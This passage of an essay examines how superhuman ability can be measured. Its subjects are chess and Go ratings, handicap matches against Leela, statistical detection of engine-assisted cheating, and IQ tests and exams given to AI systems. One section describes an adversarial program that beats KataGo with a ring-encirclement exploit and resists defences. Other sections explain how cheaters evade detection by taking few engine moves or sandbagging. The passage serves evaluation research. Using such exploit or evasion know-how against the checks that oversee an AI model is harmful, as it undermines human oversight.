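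Programs may not play in the same styles as people, so Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in over a billion games between humans on two chess websites. Cycles were most common at ratings of roughly 1,300 to 1,700, where most players are, and rarer above and below. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program for Chinese chess, reports the same pattern in online games between humans.

The commenters on *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* disagreed about what this means for Humman. The one who cited the model thought Humman's mistake was to put the cycles at the top of the scale, where there are fewest. Another replied that Humman goes wrong much earlier, because he is nowhere near the top, and a difference in skill between two players picked at random will outweigh any difference in style. But this commenter expected style to matter more among the very best, since they mostly play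 opponents of nearly equal strength. Different people lead at slow chess, fast chess and Chess960, a variant with a shuffled starting position.

Both commenters can be right, because the model describes how many styles exist at each level, while the second commenter asks how often style decides a game. A 10-point lead predicts a score of only 51 to 49, so even a small advantage in style can reverse it. No ordinary difference in style will make up the gap between Humman and a player hundreds of points stronger. A program slightly ahead of one champion may therefore just have a style that is awkward for that champion, but a lead of 400 points over many different opponents needs a better explanation than style.

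### Why grandmasters could not grade the engines

Experts can also try to judge strength by looking at the moves. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this works only up to the experts' own level. A chess grandmaster's grades of programs' moves would have ranked programs fairly well for a few decades after 1970. By the late 1990s her grades would have begun to be less reliable, because the moves she preferred were not always the ones that won.

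Suppose a human player marks 100 moves by each of two engines, giving a point whenever she would have played the same move. Each engine differs from her ten times, so both score 90%, even though five of the first engine's differing moves are mistakes and all ten of the second engine's are better than hers.

Manheim adds that a grandmaster who played the engines could not necessarily tell one slightly better than herself from one far better. The difference did show in competition between programs, which is how we know that engines were not wildly better than the top grandmasters for around ten years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, whereas now they dominate completely.

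In Go, experts famously misjudged a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo during its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Convention called for a stone closer to the edge, and commentators at first suspected a mistake. DeepMind said that AlphaGo's network had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. AlphaGo won the game, and "move 37" became shorthand for superhuman creativity.

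AlphaGo's rare move could not have proved superhuman strength by itself. In the fourth game Lee also played a move that AlphaGo had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and he won. Most moves that rare are bad, and only the rest of the game could show that these two were good. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, though five games against one person leave a wide margin of error. Much stronger evidence came around the end of 2016, when an improved version won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without losing any. A program with less than a 95% chance of winning each game would do this less than 5% of the time, so the improved version's lead was probably at least 500 points in fast games.

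Few domains offer a contest like this. Manheim gives the example of an AI system that finds cancer on a scan where no human can see it. If examiners mark the system against doctors' judgments, the discovery counts as an error. Checking whether the patient has a visible tumour a year later could correct the mark, but Manheim doubts that anyone would check. Treatments are harder to evaluate, because a doctor who rejects a strange prescription prevents anyone from finding out whether it would have worked. Self-driving cars can be judged by their accidents, but they must obey the speed limit, so nobody learns whether they could drive safely at speeds no human could manage.

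The argument seems right about grading, but these examples suggest that competition is not the only alternative. Whether the tumour appears doesn't depend on what the doctors thought. The most serious difficulty arises when humans both judge an idea and decide whether anyone gets to try it. A human player can find out whether an engine is slightly or far better than she is by playing it with a head start.

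### Giving away a rook

When one side wins nearly every game, a handicap brings the score closer to even, so each game gives more information. In chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, such as a knight (knight odds) or a rook (rook odds). Since about 2024, special versions of Leela have played such games on Lichess.

Sadler, an English grandmaster, reported early results for the knight-odds version. Playing without its g1 knight, it scored 237.5 points in 245 games against opponents with an average rating of 2,306. This gave it a *performance rating* of 2,901, the rating at which a player would be expected to achieve that score. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, did better but still lost in blitz, 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he drew a match at queen odds in bullet, which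 is slightly faster than blitz and gives each player very little time for the whole game.

Casual online games tend to overstate an engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that analyses games at many handicaps, suggests two reasons. People who begin to win consistently stop playing or choose a smaller handicap, while those who lose find it interesting and carry on. The engine, Leela, also moves quickly, which tempts its opponents to hurry. A commenter added that people may resign early because they can always play another game.

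A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 removed much of this bias. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games at rook odds, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. The players met at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and earned prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Lichess with the engine Stockfish, and some lost with accuracies of 90% to 92%.

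The human players' ratings averaged only 2,166, so Leela's performance rating was 2,321. With the same handicap, its performance rating had been 2,909 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly in blitz games.

| Handicap | Speed | Opponents | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly blitz | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2,714 | 44.5–14.5 |
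| Rook | Slow | Jerusalem players, average 2,166 | 22–9 |

The difference of almost 600 points between the last two rows comes largely from how long the humans could think. Given enough time, a master who is a rook ahead can exchange pieces and reach a simple, winning endgame. Some of the difference may also come from the players, since 12 of the 17 who took rook odds in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games rook odds makes an even match for a player rated about 2,400, and knight odds for one rated about 2,600. Even within chess, therefore, no single figure measures how far Leela is above humans.

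In another handicap, smaller than full queen odds, Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the organisers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore the engine over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at the fastest settings, so the organisers let players have three minutes per game plus one second per move. International Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at this speed before one of them, Jeffery Xiong, won the prize with a total of 20–14. Nobody else had a winning score, although players could try again after a bad run. The games Leela lost lasted more than 70 moves on average, even though most players would expect it to resign in the starting position.

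These results show a large advantage over human opponents, but it is hard to convert into Elo points. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) suggests that each point of material is worth roughly 70 Elo points, so a knight, at three points of material, is worth about 210. If Leela plays at 2,600 in slow games without a knight, this rule puts its full strength at about 2,810, slightly below the best humans ever, which is absurd. The rule may be useful for comparing one handicap with another, but starting without a knight evidently lowers an engine's rating by far more than 210 points against a strong player with time to think.

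Leela Chess Zero reports that in handicap games, the engine's regular networks played increasingly badly as more pieces were removed. With bishops missing, the network played as if they were still on the board and did not account for the gaps their absence left among the pawns. Ordinary Leela was far beyond human level from the normal starting position but much weaker in positions it rarely met in training. The developers had to train a separate network for handicap play.

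LeelaPieceOdds's developers later improved it so much that earlier estimates of its limits were badly wrong. According to a forum post, *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, they first expected it to compete at knight odds with blitz players rated about 2,400 on Lichess. It now beats those players heavily even when starting without either knight. If an early version had lost at two-knight odds, that would have put an upper bound on that version's performance, but not on what a program could achieve against the same players.

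Winning from such positions is also different from playing perfectly. A commenter on *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* describes two imaginary programs that never turn a winning position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss. The first chooses the safe moves most likely to confuse a human. The second offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn, resigns when it is theoretically lost, and otherwise gives its opponent as few chances to go wrong as it can. If chess is a draw with best play, nobody can beat either program from the normal starting position, but the first would beat every human and the second might have a beginner's rating. If it had to start without a rook, the second would resign before its first move. Elo ratings and handicap matches measure success against fallible opponents, which is what "superhuman" means here, so they would not detect the second program's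 ability.

### Grandmasters as pupils

Humman believed that players at the top had no ideas left to learn. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested a similar idea on real grandmasters, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had become superhuman at chess by playing against itself.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that could explain why it chose a plan in particular positions. They kept patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that could be taught. To test whether a pattern could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether that version learned to choose the stronger version's moves. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles of the same kinds. All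 four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's advantage, and that even elite players did not already know them all. However, the experiment was small, and practice alone may explain part of the gain. It also treated AlphaZero's own moves as the correct answers, which is credible only because the program had already proved its strength in competition. Finally, the researchers selected the puzzles by looking inside the program, which an observer who sees only its moves could not do.

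### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

By 2022 few people doubted that the best Go programs were superhuman. That year Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked one of the strongest, KataGo, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

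The program that beat KataGo was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could easily beat it. In its most successful attack, it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger to the whole group until it was too late to save it. Humans could also learn this attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 out of 15 online games against a KataGo-based program.

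KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

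These results form a cycle, which ratings cannot represent. The adversary loses to amateurs, although the Elo formula predicts that it will beat them easily. Its 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, and KataGo is far stronger than any amateur. The spinning-top model did not lead anyone to expect a cycle between the top of the scale and a level so far below it. But Czarnecki and colleagues had based the model on sampled players, and none of those had trained solely to beat one particular opponent. They did mention that humans had found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and argued that cycles can cause more trouble for learning programs than for people.

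KataGo's rating still summarises its average strength against opponents who play ordinary Go well, and by that measure it remains superhuman. It would fail Ismail's stricter definition, which requires that no human ever outperform the program. Someone who watched it win thousands of normal games would see no sign of the weakness, while someone who saw only Pelrine's 15 games might conclude that it was worse than a good amateur. To test whether a program is strong everywhere, an examiner has to let opponents study it, search for its mistakes and exploit the same mistake more than once. A human professional who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game, but a program whose network stays fixed between games can keep losing to the same trick.

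## Telling a chess engine from a strong human by the moves

The programs in those matches played under their own names, but a human player may secretly be getting moves from an engine. A chess official then has to judge from the moves whether a person of that player's strength could have found them. Chess probably has the best-developed methods for inferring superhuman help from behaviour, because engines are far stronger than any human and millions of recorded games show how people play without engines.

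The main method comes from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who is also an International Master. His *Chess Research and Public Interests* (2026) traces his interest to the 2006 world championship, when Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik of using an engine because so many of Kramnik's moves matched one's choices. A raw count of matches can't settle such a case, because even a beginner will match the engine when every other move loses the queen. Regan started from the principle that the wider the gap in value between the best move and the rest, the more likely a strong human is to find it.

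### Putting a probability on every move

An engine first gives every legal move a value in pawns. If the best move is worth +0.50 to the player and another is worth +0.10, the second move loses 0.40. These losses are almost the only chess in the model, which has no representation of the pieces or the board. The player's skill enters through two numbers, a *sensitivity* $s$ and a *consistency* $c$. In the simpler of two versions that Regan (2024) gives in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, the probability of playing move $i$ is

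$$p_i = p_1 \exp\left[-\left(\frac{\delta_i}{s}\right)^c\right],$$

where $\delta_i$ is the value that move $i$ loses and $p_1$, the probability of the best move, is whatever makes all the probabilities add up to 1. A player with a low $s$ notices small differences in value, while a high $c$ makes serious blunders rare.

The table applies this formula to a position with four legal moves. Both players have a $c$ of 0.5, and the values of $s$ are invented.

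| Value lost (pawns) | Stronger player ($s = 0.1$) | Weaker player ($s = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (best move) | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| 0.10 | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| 0.40 | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.90 | 3.2% | 10.2% |

The weaker player is three times as likely to make the worst move but still finds the best one nearly half the time. Seeing the best move is therefore weak evidence for the stronger player, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4.

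Regan's preferred version replaces the formula with $p_i = p_1^{\exp[(\delta_i/s)^c]}$, so that the probability of a worse move is a power of $p_1$ instead of a multiple of it. Regan's *Time and Difficulty* (2024) adds a third number, $h$, which allows for moves that look good when the engine has searched only a little way ahead. He fitted the numbers to slow in-person games from 2010 to 2019, grouping the players by rating from 1,025 to 2,825. Each rating in that range corresponds to a typical $s$, $c$ and $h$.

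Regan can also work backwards from a set of moves to the rating whose parameters fit them best, which he calls an *Intrinsic Performance Rating*. Unlike an Elo rating, it gives a player credit for a brilliant defence in a lost game. Ratings above 2,825 are extrapolations, because too few humans have played at that level to fit the model to them.

### From two hundred moves to one number

To test a player, Regan takes the parameters for the player's official rating. For each position $i$ that the player faced, the model gives a probability $r_i$ that someone with that rating would choose the engine's favourite move. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the player did choose it and 0 otherwise. The z-score, as Turk and Polson (2026) write it in *Chess Signatures of Play*, is then

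$$z = \frac{\sum m_i - \sum r_i}{\sqrt{\sum r_i(1-r_i)}}.$$

It measures how many standard deviations the number of matches lies above what the rating predicts.

For example, a player rated 2,100 might face 200 positions in a tournament. In 40 of them the best move is fairly obvious, and the model gives the player a 90% chance of finding it. In the other 160 the chance is 40%. The expected number of moves that match the engine's is $36 + 64 = 100$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3.6 + 38.4}$, or about 6.5. If the player matches the engine 130 times, the z-score is $30/6.5$, or about 4.6.

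These figures are close to real ones. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), an article for arbiters, gives an expected rate of about 50 matches per 100 moves for a player rated 2,100. The rate rises only from 39 at a rating of 1,400 to 61 at 2,800, so the imaginary player's 65% is above world-championship level. Because the range is so narrow, a detector needs many moves. Over 25 similar positions instead of 200, a 65% match rate would give a z-score of only 1.6, which honest players exceed about once in twenty tests.

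The formula treats the moves as independent, but a player who has worked out a long plan will find several good moves in a row. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, therefore lowers the z-score by 10% to 15%, a correction he checked on millions of randomly assembled sets of games. This gives the imaginary player a z-score between 3.9 and 4.2. Regan also runs two further tests, one that also counts moves that tie for best and one that measures how much value the player's inferior moves lost.

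The difficulty of the positions can reverse the conclusion. Regan's quick screening test compares players only with the average for their rating, and he finds that a high score often returns to normal once his full model accounts for the positions. The Spectrum, a student newspaper in Buffalo, reports his analysis of a game by Hans Niemann, the grandmaster involved in a 2022 dispute with Magnus Carlsen. Niemann matched the engine 71% of the time, about 10 percentage points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually does, but the game had been easy to play and the model had projected 69%.

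### How unlikely is unlikely enough

An honest player gets a z-score of 4 or more about once in 31,574 tests. An official needs to know how likely it is that a player with such a score was honest. That also depends on how common cheating is, so the odds of cheating aren't simply 30,000 to 1. Regan's rough estimate is that 1 player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, and 1 in 50 to 100 online. Dividing 30,000 by 10,000 gives odds of just 3 to 1 in person, while dividing it by 100 gives 300 to 1 online. The same moves might therefore justify a ban online but only a closer look in person.

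Someone who checks enough honest players will eventually find an extraordinary performance, which Regan calls the *look-elsewhere effect*. He estimates that prize-giving events produce close to 100,000 player records a year, so about three honest players a year should reach a score of 4 by luck. If ten cheaters also reach 4, the official has thirteen suspects, three of them innocent. At a threshold of 5, luck would produce an innocent suspect only about once in 35 years.

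All these odds assume that every cheater reaches the threshold. Regan argues that they hold even if only a tenth of cheaters do, because honest players' chances of reaching it generally fall by the same factor. This argument is reasonable if the test misses cheaters because it lowers everyone's score. It fails if most cheaters use the engine too rarely to score 4, since honest players still reach 4 once in 31,574 tests. In that case, the likelihood ratio drops to about 3,000, and the odds for in-person play become roughly 3 to 1 against cheating.

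The International Chess Federation (FIDE) has turned this reasoning into rules. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set a threshold score of 5.00 for games in person and 4.25 for games online, the same thresholds as in its *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2022). An honest player would exceed 5.00 about once in 3.5 million tests and 4.25 about once in 100,000. Regan's method is the only one FIDE has approved. A score above the threshold creates a presumption of cheating, and if FIDE then brings a case, the player has to prove innocence. The thresholds are meant to give 99% to 99.9% confidence that the player cheated, which FIDE considers enough to satisfy the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

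A score of 2.50 can support other evidence of cheating. Regan gives the example of a player found with a phone. Suppose arbiters catch 500 players with phones in a year. If all of them were innocent, one would reach a score of 4 only about once in 60 years, so the phone and the moves together are far stronger evidence than either alone. But investigators must not choose the extra evidence after seeing the score, because they could then count any rare trait, such as wearing green sneakers, against a suspect. Websites can also record clicks, the timing of moves and switches between windows. If this record gives an independent z-score of 3.5 and the moves give another 3.5, Regan combines them, with equal weight, into $(3.5 + 3.5)/\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.95.

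### Forty-five and a half out of forty-six

Accusers often skip the second half of this reasoning. In November 2023 Kramnik, a former world champion, insinuated that Hikaru Nakamura might have cheated on the website Chess.com. Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 blitz games with three minutes per player, and Kramnik thought the streak too improbable. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) identifies this inference as the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence.

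The streak was also less improbable than it sounds. Nakamura's rating on the site was about 3,300, while his opponents averaged 2,933. Maharaj and colleagues convert the difference into an 89% chance of winning each game and calculate the probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games:

$$46 \times 0.8916^{45} \times 0.1084 \approx 0.0286,$$

or about 1 in 35. For the prior, they use a remark by Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, that the rate of cheating online "must be 1 in 10,000". They also assume that a cheater would be certain to produce the streak. The odds in favour of innocence therefore fall from 10,000 to 1 to 286 to 1, which is a 99.6% chance that Nakamura did not cheat.

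Nearly all of that confidence comes from Anand's remark. On these assumptions, the streak multiplies the odds that Nakamura cheated by 35, and Maharaj and colleagues show that with a prior of about 1 in 500, his probability of innocence is 93.5%. With the rate of 1 in 100 that Regan suggests for online chess, it would be 74%. That isn't a fair estimate for Nakamura either, because Regan's rate covers online players in general, and assuming that every cheater would score 45.5 out of 46 strongly biases the result against the accused. If one cheater in ten would do so, the 74% rises to 97%.

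Nakamura's own defence was that Kramnik had cherry-picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject it, citing the likelihood principle, under which the meaning of a set of data doesn't depend on the rule for when to stop collecting it. But the principle doesn't seem to cover this case, because the objection is that Kramnik left most of the data out. If we cut 3,500 games against similar opponents into 76 separate blocks of 46, the probability that at least one block contains such a streak is

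$$1 - (1 - 0.0286)^{76} \approx 0.89.$$

An honest player of Nakamura's strength would probably have a streak like this at some point. According to Turk and Polson, Chess.com ran nearly 2,000 reports on his games and found no cheating.

### Good moves in the wrong places

Regan's z-score ignores which positions a player's matches with the engine came from, because it compares only the total number of matches with the expected total. More data does not fix this. For example, if a player has an 80% chance of finding the engine's move in each of ten easy positions and a 30% chance in each of ten hard ones, the expected total is 11. A player who matches in eight easy positions and three hard ones gets a z-score of 0, and so does one who matches in three easy positions and eight hard ones. But an honest player would match in eight or more of the hard positions only about once in 600 tries.

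Turk and Polson prove the general point. If we keep the positions fixed and shuffle the good and bad moves among them, the z-score stays exactly the same, as do the match rate and the average accuracy. They propose a test that also uses the order of the moves. Imagine a graph with the difficulty of each position on one axis and the accuracy of the player's move on the other, and a line joining the points in the order of play. The *Lévy area* measures how far this line circles in one direction or the other:

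$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(c_{t-1}q_t - c_t q_{t-1}\right),$$

where $c_t$ is the difficulty at move $t$ and $q_t$ is the accuracy.

Suppose four successive positions have difficulties of 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the player makes one excellent move (accuracy 1) and three poor ones (accuracy 0). The average accuracy is a quarter wherever the excellent move falls, but the area is +½ if that move comes just after the hard position and −½ if it comes just before. Turk and Polson expect the areas to average about zero for honest players and to be positive for players who turn to an engine when the game gets difficult.

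In this example, however, the area is zero if the excellent move comes in the hard position itself, where one would expect an engine's help to appear. Turk and Polson's simulated cheaters improve one move *after* the difficulty rises, which is the pattern the area measures. Their full test includes five other areas, which might detect help in the hard position, but these added almost nothing in the simulation. Honest players may also show the delayed pattern, because someone who thinks for twenty minutes in a hard position has often planned the next move as well.

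A single game gives little evidence, so Turk and Polson combine evidence across games. They start with a score of 1 and multiply it after every game by a factor that depends on how unusual the game would be for an honest player. A game so unusual that only 1% of honest games would match it multiplies the score by 4.45, while a typical game multiplies it by 0.64. They flag the player if the score reaches 100. If the model of honest play is right, an honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever being flagged, however many games are monitored. Repeating an ordinary 1% test after every round would flag far more honest players.

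Turk and Polson then varied how many moves per game came from the engine. Each simulated game had 40 analysed moves, and each match had 40 games.

| Assisted moves per game | Probability of detection in a match |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Close to 0 |
| 8 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1.00 |

Even with 1,600 moves to examine, the test therefore misses most players who take a fifth of their moves from an engine.

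The order of the moves can supplement the averages but not replace them. Turk and Polson tested both methods on single games, scoring each by the chance that it rates a random assisted game as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing would score 0.5. When the cheater had a little help on every move, a detector based on averages scored 1.00 and the order-based test scored 0.59. When they rearranged an honest player's moves so that the best ones fell in the hardest positions, the averages scored 0.49 and the order-based test scored 0.95. A combination of the two scored at least 0.94 in both cases.

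All of these players were simulated. One had roughly Nakamura's accuracy, and the test never flagged it in 400 runs of 46 games, which shows that high accuracy alone does not trigger a flag. The result is not evidence about Nakamura himself, because the simulated player was designed to be honest and Turk and Polson did not analyse Nakamura's games. It is still unknown whether the test works on real players.

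### Two moves a game

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured the effect of fewer than five assisted moves in a game. Two copies of Stockfish played each other at about 1,500 Elo, and a full-strength engine could choose one or two of White's moves. Each average comes from a million games.

| Assisted moves | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One | 0.705 |
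| Two | 0.822 |

Two assisted moves were worth about 255 rating points. People would gain less, because they are worse than engines at winning from a good position. Keren suggests subtracting 0.08 from the score to adjust for this, based on a comparison with human games on Lichess. That leaves a score of 0.63 for one assisted move.

Keren's simulated players differ from Turk and Polson's, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is large. Two assisted moves are enough to transform the results, yet a player who gets eight per game is detected from the moves only 15% of the time. A superhuman contribution can therefore decide an outcome while barely showing in the average quality of the work. An examiner who grades a long proof or plan line by line could find ordinary competence almost everywhere and give too little weight to the two steps that made it succeed.

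When a player gets engine help on only two moves per game, the results would be better evidence of it than the moves. Over 40 games with White, such a player would score about 33 points instead of 21, at least 3.9 standard deviations above expectation. But a fast-improving teenager also scores far above expectation, so results alone can't show whether the strength is the player's own. FIDE dismisses as "manifestly unfounded" any complaint based solely on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating.

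### What other domains would need

A cheating investigation tests whether a known person is playing above their own rating. An examiner looking for superhuman ability in an unknown player could use the same model with the parameters of the best humans. Suppose the model predicted that someone rated 2,800 would match the engine in 122 of 200 positions, and the unknown player matched it in 160. The z-score would be about 5.5, or 4.7 to 5.0 after Regan's correction for dependence. That would be strong evidence that no unaided human chose the moves, but it would not distinguish a superhuman program from a person secretly using an engine.

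This works because the examiner already has a superhuman engine to compare the player with. Regan lists Stockfish 16 at 3,544, about 700 points above the best humans, so its first choice is usually a good stand-in for the best move. Measuring a player's strength requires a reference at least as strong as the player, so a future program much stronger than Stockfish would be misjudged in the same way as the engines graded by Manheim's grandmaster. Moves better than Stockfish's would count as mistakes, and the program's intrinsic rating would come out too low.

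A somewhat weaker reference might be enough to show that the suspect is beyond human level if the two agree with each other more than humans agree with either. This is plausible in chess, where one move is often clearly best, but much less so in architecture or experimental design, where two outstanding pieces of work may have almost nothing in common. In those fields, a brilliant solution unlike any reference would score no better than a bad one.

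The model of human error may be even harder to reproduce. Regan had hundreds of thousands of games by people whose skill was already known, and every position had a complete list of legal moves. He suggests that the same mathematics could apply to multiple-choice tests that give partial credit for reasonable wrong answers. For a mathematical proof, an examiner would have to list the steps available at each point and value them all. The examiner would also need to know how often mathematicians of a given ability choose each step, and there is no obvious source for that data.

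The human baseline changes over time, even in chess. During the pandemic, official ratings froze while young players kept improving, and Regan says that estimating their true strength became his most important scientific role. Without those estimates, honest teenagers would have had high z-scores because the model would have compared their play with outdated ratings. A baseline for scientists or programmers would also go out of date as they learned new methods and got better tools.

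A player can also distort the baseline deliberately. FIDE's definition of cheating includes *sandbagging*, which means playing below one's ability to lower one's rating before an event where a low rating is an advantage. If a 2,300-strength player has sandbagged down to 1,900, their normal play will look suspiciously good, but if they keep underperforming, their moves will fit the false rating and the z-score will be unremarkable. Turk and Polson warn that a player's failure to trigger their alarm is not evidence of innocence. A low score is equally poor evidence that a hidden player lacks superhuman ability, since the player may have used it only twice a game or may have chosen human moves throughout, as engines trained to imitate people do.

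## IQ tests and exams made for humans

Regan needed hundreds of thousands of chess games to work out how people of a given skill play, but an IQ test comes with a human baseline. Before publishing the test, its makers give it to a large group of people, the *norming sample*, and they score later takers against that group. An observer might hope to give a hidden player such a test and learn from the score whether the player is more intelligent than any human.

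### A rank, not an amount

IQ test makers rank a taker's number of correct answers within the norming sample, usually among people of the same age. The taker's IQ is the value at that rank on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores 84% of the sample gets an IQ of 115, and someone who outscores 97.7% gets 130. An IQ of 160 is $(160 - 100)/15 = 4$ standard deviations above the mean, which about 1 person in 31,600 would reach.

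| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | How many people reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in about 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in about 76 billion |

Among the 8 billion people alive, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of roughly 195, so higher scores can't be calibrated against any living person. An IQ of 250 would rank a machine first among about $10^{23}$ people, far more than have ever lived.

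Real tests reach their limit much sooner. If the norming sample has 2,000 people, the top scorer ranks 1 in 2,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 149. Test makers can report higher scores only by assuming that the bell curve keeps the same shape beyond anyone they tested.

Differences between IQ scores don't measure amounts of ability either. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100, although both are 15 points. Similarly, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. An IQ score gives only a rank, so it can't show that a machine *greatly* exceeds the best humans, as a superintelligence must.

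### What a perfect score leaves open

If a taker gets a share $p$ of some kind of question wrong, the probability of answering $n$ of them correctly in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A perfect score on 60 questions therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the test-taker's error rate is below about 5%. It hardly distinguishes between test-takers below that rate. Someone who errs once in 100 questions would get all 60 right 55% of the time, and someone who errs once in 1,000 would do so 94% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.7. An examiner could use thousands of questions to tell them apart, but harder questions would usually be quicker.

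Even a very hard exam can fail to show whether an AI system is better than the best humans who take it. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2026, two AI companies claimed perfect scores for their systems, and 7 of the 666 contestants also got one. The score puts the systems level with the top 1% of contestants, but the maximum is 42, so it can't show whether they were better than those seven. The exam is also so short that a system that fails a third of such problems would still solve all six about 9% of the time.

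Professional mathematicians don't enter the Olympiad, so even a system that clearly beat every contestant would only be superhuman compared with school students working under exam conditions.

ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small interactive environments, has a different kind of ceiling because humans can solve every environment. A machine that solves them all has matched people on this measure but can't surpass them. The test was a good way to find something machines lacked. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model can remember. The same model scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

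The failures behind the lower score came from the combination of model and harness. Someone who had seen only that score might have concluded that Astra itself could not solve the remaining third of the test. Humans also depend on equipment (few could sit the Olympiad without paper), but examiners know roughly what equipment a human needs.

### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

Psychologists care about IQ scores mainly because they predict other things. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, mentions job performance, educational attainment and health. This predictive power is part of what Burden calls *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Burden's point about the dog that can't read is that a test may have this validity in one population but not in another.

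A machine may lose points for reasons unrelated to intelligence, as the dog does, or gain them that way. For example, some IQ tests ask people to repeat a string of digits backwards. People who can manage longer strings also tend to reason better, so the task helps measure how well people reason. A few lines of code can reverse a million digits, which is a superhuman score on that part of the test, but the score gives no reason to expect the program to do well in a new job.

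Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make this argument about language models. They cite a 2024 study by Wasilewski and Jablonski as evidence that current models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but they think this obviously doesn't establish human-level general intelligence. At best, solving such puzzles correlates with some broader capacity in one species, humans. Even taken at face value, an above-average score only means an IQ over 100, and the best humans score far higher than that.

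Any IQ score for a model also depends on how the examiner gave the test. A model that gets a picture puzzle as an image may fail because it misreads a shape, whereas a written description already identifies the pattern's parts. An examiner who lets the model try ten times and keeps the best result is not testing it under the same conditions as the norming sample.

The most awkward condition is whether the model has seen the questions before. Say it memorised the answers to 60% of the puzzles during training and can solve half of the rest. Its score is

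$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8,$$

so it gets 80% although it can solve only 50% of new puzzles. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, raise this possibility about the very high scores of the newer chatbots they tested. The obvious remedy is to write new puzzles of the same kind and see whether the score falls. The new puzzles then need human norms of their own, because they might be easier or harder than the old ones.

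Burden prefers to describe ability in terms of what makes a task hard. An examiner who tests a system on mazes can report the largest maze it reliably solves instead of the percentage it got right. This figure doesn't change if somebody adds a hundred easy mazes to the test, and it doesn't require a sample of humans for comparison. But the examiner has to know what makes a maze hard for this system, and that may not be size.

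### The case against a single line

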